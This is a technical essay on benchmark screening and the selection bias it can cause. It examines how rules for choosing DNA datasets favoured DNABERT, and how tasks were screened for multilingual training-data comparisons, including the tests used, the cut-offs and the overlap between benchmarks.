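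| Dataset | DNABERT | DNABERT-2 | HyenaDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatin accessibility | 71.3 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| CpG methylation | 89.6 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Histone marks | 76.7 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| Enhancers (Genomic Benchmarks) | 71.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Enhancers (Nucleotide Transformer) | 82.9 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| All promoters | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 95.1 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
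| **Average** | **83.0** | **81.4** | **81.1** |

To estimate how reliable this order is, suppose every dataset's seed variation were at the 1.41-point limit and independent of the others. An average over seven datasets and three seeds would then have a standard error of 1.41/√21, or 0.31 points, and the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of 0.44. DNABERT's lead of 1.6 points over DNABERT-2 is nearly four times that. DNABERT-2 leads HyenaDNA by only 0.4 points, and seed variation would reverse a true gap of that size about 20% of the time. That lead also depends on the enhancers dataset from Genomic Benchmarks, without which HyenaDNA would be second, by 83.2 to 82.9.

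### A stability cut-off that moves with the collection

If the logarithms are normally distributed, about 16% of them will be more than one standard deviation above the average, so the stability rule will reject about four of 26 datasets however good or bad the collection is. If every dataset were ten times noisier, the cut-off would be ten times higher and the same datasets would fail.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the logarithms were normally distributed and found no clear departure from normality (p = 0.15), but with 26 values this is weak evidence that the distribution is normal. Even if it is exactly normal, we can only use that to predict how many datasets the rule will reject, not to judge whether 1.41 points is too much noise for ranking models.

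The rule would reject datasets even if they were all equally noisy, because an estimate from three seeds is so uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed and the true seed variation is σ, the chance that three seeds give a standard deviation above a cut-off c is

P(s > c) = e^(−c²/σ²)

If all 26 datasets had the same σ, the rule's cut-off would fall at about 1.42σ, and 13% of the datasets (three or four) would exceed it by chance. With the cut-off at 1.41 points, a dataset with a true σ of 1 point would fail 14% of the time, and one with a σ of 2 points would pass 39% of the time.

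The rule also applies the same limit to measures on different scales. The ten histone datasets from the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). On a yes/no dataset with equal numbers of each answer and errors evenly split between them, MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The same instability is therefore twice as large in MCC as in accuracy, so a limit of 1.41 points in MCC corresponds to about 0.7 points of accuracy.

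None of the ten histone datasets, which are scored by MCC, made it into the final seven. Units can't be the whole reason, because one of the ten lost to a network trained from scratch. The datasets that passed also had other advantages. BEND's chromatin score averages over 125 cell types, which reduces noise, and BEND's three datasets have 600,000 to 2 million sequences each, while the histone datasets have about 33,000 or fewer each.

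Tang and colleagues attribute the variation to different pretraining initialisations, but in their experimental details, the three seeds apply to the downstream tests. If only the downstream classifier changed, neither the rule nor the standard error calculated above measured any of the noise from pretraining.

### Instability that seeds do not reveal

Repeating a test with new seeds can't reveal a fault that affects every run the same way. *Same model, better performance* (Greco and Rawlik, 2025) reports such a fault in BEND's CpG methylation task, one of the seven datasets that Tang and colleagues kept.

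BEND stores its examples in genome order. During training, a program loads them into a small buffer and shuffles them there. For this task, the buffer holds 200 of the hundreds of thousands of training examples, so each batch contains many neighbours. More than a third of consecutive sequences overlap, typically by 90% of their length, and networks learn less well from batches of near-duplicates.

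The fix was to shuffle the whole dataset once before storing it. These are the scores (AUROC × 100) before and after.

| Model | BEND's default loading | Shuffled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA (smallest version) | 86.8 | 90.0 |
| DNABERT-2 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-LM | 89.0 | 91.9 |

All three models improved after shuffling, but by different amounts. DNABERT-2 went from slightly ahead of ResNet-LM, a convolutional model that BEND's developers pretrained as a baseline, to almost a point behind it. With the default shuffling, scores also depended on the number of parallel data-loading processes. HyenaDNA scored 86.8 with one process and 87.8 with 15, so a laboratory with a better computer could get a better score for the same model.

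CpG methylation contributes more to DNABERT's lead in Tang and colleagues' ranking than any other dataset, accounting for 37% of its margin over DNABERT-2 and 36% of its margin over HyenaDNA. If their tests used BEND's original loading program, part of that lead could arise because poor shuffling lowers some models' scores more than others'. An evaluator can check for such a fault by changing settings that shouldn't matter, such as the buffer size, and seeing whether the scores change.

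### Frozen models against fully trained networks

The from-scratch networks had three advantages over DNABERT. All their weights could adapt to the dataset, while most of DNABERT's were frozen. The team tried three learning rates for them but only one for the classifier on top of DNABERT. There were also three from-scratch networks, so if all four models were equally good, DNABERT would come first on only a quarter of the datasets.

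This makes a pass more convincing and a failure less so. On one dataset, the convolutional network beat DNABERT by 7.9 points. The dataset may be easy to learn from its own examples, but DNABERT may also have lost because it was frozen. Fine-tuning DNABERT on the six datasets that failed would help distinguish these explanations.

In another respect, the baselines were weak. The convolutional network, which read DNA in BPE pieces, had only two layers.

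The results in *BEND* (Marin, Teufel and colleagues, 2023) show how much the choice of baseline can matter. *BEND* tested the released version of DNABERT with its weights frozen. It also trained two networks from scratch: a two-layer convolutional network that read single letters, and Basset, an established convolutional network designed for this kind of data.

| Dataset | DNABERT, small version (Tang and colleagues) | DNABERT, released version | Two-layer network | Basset |
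|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatin accessibility | 71.3 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| CpG methylation | 89.6 | 91 | 84 | 93 |
| Histone marks | 76.7 | 79 | 76 | 74 |

(The histone figures are less certain. BEND's discussion of its results gives 74 for DNABERT and 72 for Basset, which doesn't match its table.)

On chromatin accessibility, the small DNABERT scored about 4 points lower than BEND's two-layer network and 14 lower than Basset. Basset also beat DNABERT on CpG methylation. These comparisons are rough because training details differ between the two studies, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. If Tang and colleagues had used Basset as a baseline, both datasets would probably have failed the screening. DNABERT would still lead on the remaining five, but its margin over DNABERT-2 would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.9.

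### How often noise passes the scaling rule

A line fitted to a short series of random numbers often has an R² above 0.4. If pretraining data has no effect on a dataset's scores and they vary only by chance, half the fitted lines will still slope upwards. The chance that an upward line also has an R² above 0.4 depends on how many amounts of pretraining data the evaluator tried.

| Points on the line | Chance that pure noise passes |
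|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.5% |

With five points, about one noise-only dataset in eight would pass, or three out of 26. An evaluator can also choose an acceptable false-pass rate and use the table to find how many points it requires. A rate of 2.5% takes ten pretraining runs, or fewer runs with a stricter R² threshold.

The three rules together are much harder to pass by chance than any one alone. A dataset on which all four models were equally good and more pretraining made no difference would have a one-in-four chance of passing the baseline rule, a one-in-eight chance of passing the scaling rule with five points, and about a seven-in-eight chance of passing the stability rule. If these were independent, it would pass all three less than 3% of the time, so we would expect fewer than one of 26 such datasets to pass. They aren't quite independent, because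 a lucky DNABERT score at the full amount of data helps with both the baseline comparison and the slope. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain why seven datasets passed.

That calculation assumes DNABERT has no advantage over the baselines apart from pretraining. If its tokeniser or architecture suits a dataset better than those of a BPE network, the dataset will pass the baseline rule easily, and only the scaling rule will test whether pretraining matters.

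### How selection produces a gain from nothing

Suppose an evaluator measures the pretraining benefit d on many datasets, and d follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Pretraining therefore helps on half the datasets and hurts on the other half. If the evaluator keeps only the datasets where d is positive, the average benefit on those is

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

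With an s of 3 points, the evaluator would report an average gain of 2.4 points from pretraining that does nothing on average. If the true average benefit is δ, the average on the kept datasets is

δ + s × φ(δ/s) / Φ(δ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of it that lies below a given value.

| True average benefit | Average benefit on the kept datasets |
|---|---|
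| −s (pretraining hurts) | 0.53s |
| 0 | 0.80s |
| s | 1.29s |
| 2s | 2.06s |

The bias nearly disappears when pretraining helps on almost every dataset, because selection then removes few of them. It is largest when it is unclear whether pretraining helps, and selection can even make an average loss look like a gain.

Using three baselines instead of one makes a dataset less likely to pass by luck, but it doesn't remove the bias from those that do pass. If all four models are equally good, DNABERT's average lead over the best baseline on the datasets where it wins will still be about 0.7 times the standard deviation of one model's score.

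Rerunning the tests with new seeds would remove only part of the bias, because s reflects both noise in the scores and real variation between datasets. Pretraining may help on some datasets and hurt on others. If s were all noise, the gain would vanish in a second set of runs on the same datasets. If it were all real variation, new seeds would reproduce the gain on the kept datasets every time, but that gain would still be no evidence of how pretraining would affect results on a new DNA dataset.

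Tang and colleagues' results include a count of wins that avoids this problem because it covers all the datasets they had before removing any. If the six datasets they name are the only ones where a from-scratch network did best, DNABERT won on the other 20 of 26. If DNABERT and the best baseline were equally likely to win on each dataset, DNABERT would win 20 or more about 0.5% of the time. Ten of the datasets concern similar histone marks, so they aren't 26 independent tests, and part of the advantage could come from the weak baselines. But 20 wins out of 26 is better evidence that pretraining helps than any average over the final seven datasets.

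### Why the screening model has an advantage

The screening may also have helped DNABERT rank first, because all three rules depended on its scores. They favoured datasets where DNABERT did well, had steady scores and improved with more data, and gave DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA no such advantage. They would have excluded a dataset where HyenaDNA gained a lot from pretraining but DNABERT gained nothing.

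DNABERT's scores may make it look better than it is, but the opposite bias can occur when people build a test to defeat a particular model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports signs that this kind of data collection lowers the targeted model's scores more than other models' scores, which would make the targeted model look worse than it is.

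A rough calculation shows how much the selection of datasets could have favored DNABERT. Across the seven datasets, its lead over DNABERT-2 has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the two models contribute equally to that variation, each model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the rules had picked the seven of 26 datasets where DNABERT was furthest above its usual level, its average would be about 1.2 standard deviations, or 1.5 points, too high. That is almost all of its 1.6-point lead.

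The actual rules favoured DNABERT less than that. The baseline rule removed only six datasets, and its outcome depended on fluctuations in the baselines' scores as well as DNABERT's. On the same assumptions, it would add about 0.35 points to DNABERT's average. The scaling rule's effect is harder to estimate, but the two rules together should add between 0.35 points and the earlier figure. DNABERT's lead is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks.

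BEND's full set of seven tasks allows a partial check, because its developers chose them for biological relevance rather than by DNABERT's results. Among the released models, DNABERT beat DNABERT-2 on five tasks, tied on one, and lost on gene finding, with an MCC of 0.20 against 0.43. Tang and colleagues screened only three of BEND's tasks, and gene finding wasn't among them. They also rejected all three splice-site datasets, although finding the boundaries of a gene's parts depends on splice sites. DNABERT's good results on other tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well it finds genes.

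Researchers often test new time-series forecasting methods on three to six datasets, and which datasets they choose can greatly affect how the methods rank. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets and then on smaller selections of those datasets. By choosing the right four datasets, a researcher could make any of six methods (46%) come first and put any of ten (77%) in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

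Fixed rules give an evaluator much less freedom than picking datasets by hand, and nothing suggests that Tang and colleagues chose their rules to favour DNABERT. But the evaluator still has to choose the cut-offs, the baselines and the screening model, and each choice changes which datasets pass the screening.

Tang and colleagues also used the seven datasets to test an extra pretraining task, predicting the complementary strand of DNA. These comparisons are less exposed to the bias because all the versions share DNABERT's architecture, so the choice of datasets should help them about equally. Compared with ordinary pretraining at a suitable learning rate, the extra task raised the average by 0.6 points with overlapping six-letter pieces, 1.2 with separate ones and 2.5 with BPE. The 0.6-point gain is only a little larger than the standard error of 0.44 points calculated earlier, while the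 2.5-point gain is far larger. The datasets could still bias comparisons between tokenisers, because DNABERT screened them using overlapping pieces.

### The case for removing insensitive datasets

There is a good defence against the charge of selection bias, because the screening was meant to find datasets that can rank pretraining methods. If pretraining has no effect on a dataset, two methods that differ only in their pretraining will get the same score on it, apart from noise. Including that dataset would dilute the differences on other datasets and make the ranking less certain. Dropping it doesn't hide evidence against either method, since its scores can't show which pretraining is better.

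This reply is valid for claims about how methods rank. It is reasonable to say that method A pretrains better than method B on datasets that respond to pretraining, because the claim includes how the datasets were selected. The reply isn't valid for the claim that pretraining helps, because the datasets where pretraining made no difference are evidence against that claim, and removing them guarantees a favourable answer. It also isn't valid for claims about the size of a gain. An average of 83.0 on seven datasets chosen for responding to pretraining doesn't show how much pretraining adds in DNA research generally.

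The reply also supports the scaling rule better than the baseline rule. The scaling rule directly tests whether pretraining changes the score, whereas a dataset can separate pretrained models even if a from-scratch network beats them all. On BEND's CpG methylation task, Basset beat every pretrained model, but the pretrained models' scores still ranged from 81 to 92. Removing that dataset would lose a lot of information about their order.

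Finally, a dataset may be insensitive to pretraining only for the model used to check it. On the yeast histone marks that Karpinsky and colleagues tested, for example, pretraining helped DNABERT-2 but not ConvNova. The reply therefore works only if the screening model isn't one of the models being ranked, or if the dataset is insensitive for several kinds of model.

### Ways to reduce the bias

The most direct remedy is to screen with models that won't appear in the ranking. An evaluator who wants to rank DNABERT, DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA could choose datasets using two other pretrained models with different architectures and tokenisers. Screening with a model similar in design to one being ranked would bring back some of the bias, because the two are likely to do well on the same datasets.

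If no spare models are available, the evaluator can make three selections of datasets, one with each competing model, and compare only the other two models on each. For example, DNABERT and HyenaDNA would be compared on the datasets selected with DNABERT-2. This takes three times as much screening, but no model is compared on datasets chosen using its own scores. At the least, the final ranking should use new seeds, so that a lucky run during screening doesn't also raise a model's final score.

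Another approach is to choose datasets without running any models. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) describes each dataset by features known in advance, such as its size. One of its methods, farthest-first, starts with the most unusual dataset, then repeatedly adds the dataset that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. On 112 time-series datasets, the paper's best method needed five to produce a ranking that correlated with the full ranking at a Spearman's ρ of 0.95.

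The results were less encouraging for recommender systems, where the collection had just 30 datasets and the methods were usually not significantly better than random selection. A collection of 26 DNA datasets may have the same problem. This approach also has a different aim, since it is meant to reproduce the ranking on the full collection, including any bad datasets. It can replace a selection based on model results when the purpose is to save compute, but it won't detect noisy labels or a task that pretraining can't affect.

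Evaluators should also publish every rejected dataset, the reason for its rejection, and every ranked model's score on it. Tang and colleagues' supplement covers the stability and validity results for all 26 datasets, so readers can see how the rules sorted them, but readers also need the models' scores on the rejected datasets to check a ranking. If DNABERT led by 1.6 points on the seven kept datasets and trailed on the other 19, the selection would clearly be responsible for its lead. If it led on both groups, the bias would matter much less. Publishing these scores takes some extra testing but no extra pretraining.

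The last remedy is to repeat the ranking under other cut-offs. Islam and Mohammed (2026) provide an example in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. They kept the data and forecasting methods fixed, changed one evaluation decision at a time, and found that the winner changed substantially. For the DNA screening, the decisions to vary would include the stability cut-off, the R² threshold, the baselines and the model used to screen.

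Part of this test can be done with the published scores. Stricter cut-offs can only remove datasets from the seven, and DNABERT has the highest average in 124 of the 127 possible combinations that keep at least one. DNABERT-2 beats it only when the remaining datasets are the Genomic Benchmarks enhancers, alone or with either one of the two promoter datasets. Stricter cut-offs are therefore unlikely to change the winner. Testing looser cut-offs is more important, because they would bring back datasets that DNABERT's own results helped to exclude.

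## Setting cut-offs and choosing a set of benchmarks

Cut-offs matter most where good benchmarks are scarce, as they are for most languages other than English, because a strict one may leave none. In 2024, Hugging Face needed benchmarks to compare training datasets in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Many of the existing ones were machine translations, some with stray English words in the questions. The team gathered 185 tasks, trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, and tracked their scores during training. It kept 96 tasks and called the collection FineTasks.

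*FineWeb2*, the team's June 2025 paper, defines the tests exactly and applies them to 197 tasks, keeping 84. The team screened the tasks with models trained on existing text collections, not on its own new one. This avoids the problem in the DNA screening, which used one of the competing models to help choose the datasets on which that model was ranked.

### The four tests

*FineWeb2* requires a monotonicity of at least 0.5, averaged over models trained on different text collections. The *signal-to-noise ratio* comes from the team's four seed runs on unfiltered web text. At each step s, these have an average score μₛ and a standard deviation σₛ, and the ratio averages their quotient over all n steps:

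SNR = (1/n) Σ μₛ/σₛ, at least 20

*Non-randomness* is the best model's final lead over the chance level b, in units of noise:

non-randomness = (best final score − b) / σ_end, at least 3

Here σ_end is the average of σₛ over the last five steps. *Ordering consistency* is the average Kendall's τ between the rankings r of the models at neighbouring checkpoints in the second half of training:

ordering consistency = (1/|P|) Σ τ(r(sᵢ), r(sᵢ₊₁))

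P is the set of neighbouring pairs of checkpoints. The first half of training is excluded because rankings were too erratic then. *FineWeb2* reports ordering consistency but does not use it to select tasks, because the team could not find a reliable threshold.

Consider an invented reading task with four answer options, so that chance is 25%. The developer compares text collections A, B and C.

| Tokens (billions) | A | B | C | Seed runs, average | Seed runs, σ |
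|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 27 | 29 | 27 | 27 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 30 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 32 | 31 | 28 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 33 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 0.8 |

The Spearman correlations are 0.94 for A and 0.89 for B and C, so monotonicity is 0.90. The six ratios of average to σ range from 26 to 50, giving an SNR of 35. The last five values of σ average 0.9, so non-randomness is (33 − 25)/0.9, or 8.9. The task passes all three cut-offs easily.

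The rankings after 15 billion tokens are A, C, B, then A, B, C, then A, C, B again. Each change reverses one of the three pairs, so τ is 0.33 both times and the ordering consistency is also 0.33. The task reliably ranks A as the best collection but can't separate B from C. If the true gap between B and C were 1 point, single runs with a σ of 0.9 would put them in the wrong order 22% of the time.

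Some real tasks pass most of the checks but still rank models inconsistently. The Arabic version of Belebele, a reading test, comfortably passes on monotonicity (0.61), SNR (58) and non-randomness (14.7). But its ordering consistency is 0.13, so neighbouring checkpoints ranked only about 57% of model pairs the same way. The Arabic version of HellaSwag has an ordering consistency of 0.97, which shows that the models did differ in ways a benchmark could detect and that Belebele was bad at ranking them.

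*FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) set a cut-off of 0.7 for ordering consistency when screening Finnish tasks. *FineWeb2* reports ordering consistency for 72 of its 84 tasks, and the same cut-off would remove 33 of those 72, including five of the six in Thai. That is a lot of tasks to reject using a measure that also depends on the models. If two text collections are equally good, their order should change at random on any benchmark. A low value is therefore a reason to reject a task only when other tasks rank the same models consistently.

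### The same task in different languages

The Hugging Face team was surprised that a task could work in one language and fail in another, even when both versions were translated the same way. xWinograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to, worked well in Russian but failed in French. XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, worked in six of seven languages but failed in Chinese. The team tried four implementations before it found a reliable one, which was the only one that native speakers had written. In Thai, every reasoning task was too noisy and had low monotonicity, so the team kept none.

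These results can also change from one screening to the next. *FineWeb2*'s final lists no longer include XNLI for any of the nine languages, and they keep xWinograd only for Chinese. But *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which follows *FineWeb2*'s method to compare training text in several languages, includes XNLI. An evaluator who adopts another team's list should rerun the tests on the exact version, language and scoring method they plan to use.

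When several versions of a task gave reasonable results, Hugging Face preferred one written in the language itself, then a human translation. The Finnish work gives a good reason for this. A model trained only on English text machine-translated into Finnish beat those trained on text by Finnish writers. Most of the tasks were also translations, and Kytöniemi and colleagues suspect that traces of translation in both the training text and the tasks inflated the model's scores. A translated task could pass all four tests and still lead a developer to choose translated training text.

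### Fixed and relative cut-offs

A fixed cut-off can be stricter for some tasks than for others. An SNR of at least 20 allows noise of up to 5% of the score. That is 2.5 points on a yes/no task where models score 50, but only half a point on a task where they write their answers and score 10. This happens because the score used to calculate the SNR includes the chance level.

*FineWeb2* exempts tasks with written answers from the SNR cut-off because the team wanted at least one in every language. Of the 19 such tasks on its lists, 12 have an SNR below 20. The nine of those with a reported ordering consistency average 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the 56 multiple-choice tasks. The exemption therefore kept tasks that, on average, rank models more consistently than the multiple-choice tasks that passed the cut-off.

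Kytöniemi and colleagues' noise test treats the two kinds of task more evenly because it subtracts the chance level first. For each of five prompts, they take the median and standard deviation of a model's last five results. The median has to be more than three standard deviations above chance. (They also require a separate "non-random performance" score of at least zero. No task can fail this, because they define the score so that it is never negative, but the noise test already does the job.)

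A relative rule compares tasks with one another. The DNA screening used one for stability, and its limit would have risen if all the datasets had been noisier. Qian and colleagues use relative scores to choose among hundreds of ways to run the same tests. They rank every set-up on monotonicity, non-randomness and ordering consistency, convert the ranks to percentiles, and average the three. This works well for picking the best available set-up and avoids comparing measures on different scales, but some set-up will always come first, even if none is good enough to use.

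Cut-offs are easier to defend when they come from the decision that the benchmark has to support. Suppose a developer wants to notice differences of g points between two recipes and accepts a 10% chance of choosing the worse one. With one run of each, the misordering formula requires

σ ≤ 0.55g

Detecting a difference of 1 point requires seed variation of at most 0.55 points. With three runs of each recipe, the limit rises to 0.96 points. A developer who cares only about differences of 3 points or more can use much noisier tasks.

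The cut-off should also depend on the number of models and checkpoints. With 11 checkpoints from one model, random scores would reach a monotonicity of 0.5 about 6% of the time. The average monotonicity over five independent models would almost never reach 0.5. A team with a single training run should set a cut-off above 0.5 or accept that a few of its tasks may have passed by luck.

Teams that set cut-offs don't always keep to them. *FineWeb2* requires every task to meet its criteria, but its lists include a Chinese exam collection with a monotonicity of 0.46 and the Swahili version of Belebele with 0.44. Because these estimates are rough, a task that narrowly misses a cut-off is hardly different from one that narrowly passes, so it makes sense to retest it before deciding.

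### When two tests disagree

*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (March 2026) applies similar tests to Hindi, using the checkpoints of LilMoo, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its team kept six of ten benchmarks. These included MMLU and MILU, a test of knowledge about India and other subjects. LilMoo never rose 5 points above chance on either, but the team judged that they tracked training progress. It dropped COPA and the Hindi version of XNLI for low correlation with progress, high volatility or a poor signal-to-noise ratio, although LilMoo had cleared the 5-point margin on both by 21 billion tokens.

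Keeping benchmarks that stay so close to chance is risky, though the scoring method may explain LilMoo's low results. LilMoo had to answer MMLU by letter, a format that small models often can't use. *FineWeb2* scored a Hindi version of MMLU by the text of the answers. Its best model finished nine units of noise above chance, and monotonicity was 0.68. The models and translations differ, but rescoring LilMoo by answer text would have been a sensible first step.

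The LilMoo study also could not measure ordering consistency because it had only one model. COPA scores didn't rise steadily over one run, but that doesn't show that COPA would rank two models badly.

*Tucano 2 Cool* handles a similar conflict in Portuguese by splitting its benchmarks into two sets. The easy set gives a reliable signal before 200 billion tokens, with signal-to-noise ratios above 10. Models need more than 660 billion tokens to improve on the hard set, which includes Brazilian university entrance and bar exams. Its signal-to-noise ratios are below 10, but its scores have a Spearman correlation above 0.8 with training. The paper keeps both sets and specifies when to use each, which loses less information than a single verdict would.

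The tests can also give conflicting results about how to score a task. One option is to subtract the probability that the model assigns to an answer before seeing the question, so that common phrases don't have an advantage. Qian and colleagues compared set-ups that differed only in whether they subtracted this probability. Subtracting it gave better non-randomness in 66% of comparisons but better monotonicity in only 18%. When the tests conflicted, Hugging Face usually picked the scoring method that it had already chosen for the same task in another language. That way, noise in the new language's results can't influence the choice.

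If no such precedent exists, the margin over chance can reasonably come first, since noise and ordering mean little when no model can do the task. Ordering consistency should come next, because the purpose is to rank models. Noise can come last, because more seeds or questions can often reduce it.

### Coverage and reliability

Hugging Face wanted every language to have tasks in reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning, as well as at least one task with written answers. Of the 96 tasks it kept, only IndicQA, a question-answering task, failed the criteria. Hugging Face kept it so that Telugu would have a task with written answers.

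An exception like this can have a large effect on the overall score. *FineWeb2* averages the tasks within each category, then averages the categories. IndicQA has the lowest reported SNR of the five Telugu tasks, but it counts for a quarter of the total because it is the only reading task. HellaSwag and a story-completion task share the language-understanding category, so each counts for an eighth. An evaluator who keeps a weak task for coverage can report it separately or give it a smaller weight.

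Adding more criteria makes it harder to keep suitable tasks for every language. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a project that builds and compares multilingual text collections, uses seven criteria, including how much scores vary between prompts and how often the best prompt changes. It began with 127 tasks in nine languages and kept 26 in seven, with no suitable set left for Basque or Galician. If 80% of tasks met each of seven independent criteria, only 21% would meet them all, which is close to the 20% that *HPLT 3.0* kept.

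Leaving out tasks can also change which training text appears best. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several text collections and tested them on 11 tasks. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu and MixtureVitae had nearly the same average score. MixtureVitae led by 39% to 26% on MMLU and 49% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, while FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59% on average across the other nine tasks.

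The FineWeb-Edu model was close to chance on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA. An evaluator who screened the tasks with that model alone would have dropped both, and FineWeb-Edu would have won by 5 points. *FineWeb2*'s non-randomness test avoids this by using the best model's score, so one model that has learned the task is enough to keep it. MixtureVitae probably leads because it contains a lot of instruction and reasoning text. Whether that lead should count depends on what the developer wants the finished model to do.

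### Overlap between benchmarks

A set of reliable benchmarks can still measure the same ability more than once. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks for models meant to understand physical space, such as those that guide robots. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models very similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. In one pair, the task in both benchmarks is to point to a place in an image.

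Navasardyan and Davtyan then merged each pair into one score and recalculated the overall average. This moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places. GPT-4o rose nine places, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight. These shifts show how much a model's position can depend on how often a collection happens to test what the model is good at. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't argue that the new ranking is the right one.

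To build a smaller collection, they add one benchmark at a time, choosing the one with the highest

U = g × (1 − R²)

where g is the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all models have the same score and grows as the scores spread out. R² is the share of the benchmark's variation that the benchmarks already chosen can predict. Four benchmarks retain 78.5% of the total U of all 12. The second pointing benchmark has the second-highest g, but it comes in only fifth because the first one predicts most of its scores.

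The formula doesn't account for noise, so a benchmark with random scores would look unique because the other benchmarks can't predict them. This probably isn't a serious problem for the physical benchmarks. RealWorldQA was the hardest to predict, with 68% of its variation unexplained by the other 11. It has 765 questions, so sampling error would account for less than 4% of the variation between models. For smaller or noisier benchmarks, replacing g with a gap-based signal-to-noise ratio would be safer.

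Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many independent measurements a collection contains. From the correlations between benchmarks, they calculate the variance λ along each independent direction in the scores, and then

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective dimensionality of two benchmarks on the same scale with a correlation of r is 2/(1 + r²). This is 2 if they are uncorrelated, 1.6 if r is 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, have an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96.

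Removing MMLU-Pro lowers the dimensionality by less than 0.02, but the top model falls to fourth place and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. This happens partly because the average had counted almost the same ability twice, through MMLU-Pro and a benchmark that overlaps with it. Merging the two scores fixes the weighting and keeps both sets of questions, which reduces noise. Dropping one makes more sense when the aim is to save compute.

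Overlap also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Scores on a maths benchmark and on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, have a correlation of about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard but −0.64 among 188 better-known models. Large models tend to beat small ones at everything, so correlations across a wide range of sizes can make two different abilities look alike. A developer choosing between models of one size should measure overlap at that size.

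### The cost of screening

FineTasks took 73,000 GPU hours, and training probably accounts for a small part of this. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each model needed about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 180 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 49 models would need about 9,000 hours. Hugging Face says it had to evaluate each task several times as it corrected the implementation. Checking the prompts and the scoring code on a few checkpoints before the full run could save much of the GPU time.

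Longer training runs increase the compute needed before any testing. *HPLT 3.0* used about 3,000 GPU hours to train each model on 100 billion tokens. At that rate, training a model on each of four text collections in each of nine languages would take 108,000 GPU hours.

Public checkpoints can remove the need to train new models. Nezhurina and colleagues released models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on nine text collections, along with checkpoints from throughout training. Someone with a new English benchmark can use them to measure monotonicity, the margin over chance, ordering consistency and the effect of model size. They can estimate seed variation from repeated runs in *PolyPythias* or *DataDecide*.

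At 1.7 billion parameters, the *open-sci-ref* models already show clear differences between training text collections on ARC, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and PIQA, but MMLU separates few of the collections. The ranking of collections can also change with model size. MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom at 130 million parameters but roughly matched FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion, so an evaluator should screen with models of more than one size.

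Ready-made models are harder to find for other languages. Qian and colleagues used 69 public checkpoints from three larger models to test their set-ups in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Three models provide only three pairs to rank, and the models also differ in architecture, training data and length of training. These checkpoints can show whether scores rise and beat chance, but they are weak evidence about ranking.

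### When to screen again

A screening applies to models like those used in it. Qian and colleagues scored each set-up with 2-billion-parameter models and again with models of at least 7 billion. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66 in Finnish, 0.41 in Spanish, 0.32 in French and 0.30 in Norwegian. When only the scoring method changed, accuracy was the best method 6% of the time with the small models and 37% of the time with the larger ones. The larger group has just three models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are a good reason to repeat the screening after a large increase in model size.

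A benchmark screening can become invalid when the test format changes. Hugging Face chose the FineTasks benchmarks by testing 1.5-billion-parameter models with no solved examples and scoring them on the text of each answer. It then used the tasks to rank 35 finished models, some with 72 billion parameters, but gave them five solved examples and asked for answers by letter. Several models built for a single language did well when they wrote their answers but often scored close to random on knowledge and reasoning tasks. The team suggested that these models might not have had enough training to understand the letter format. The original screening couldn't have revealed this problem because none of its models had to answer by letter.

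Overlap also changes as models improve. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by average score, effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 near the top. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, effective dimensionality fell as AI agents grew stronger. The decline disappeared on the 70 problems where the spread of results had stayed about the same, so problems that nearly every agent could now solve caused much of the decline.

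A record of the screening conditions would therefore be more useful than a fixed expiry date. It should include the range of model sizes and training tokens, the format, and the gap between the best models relative to the noise. The benchmark needs screening again when new models fall outside that range or when the leading models differ by less than the noise. The table gives a starting point for acting on the results.

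| Result | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
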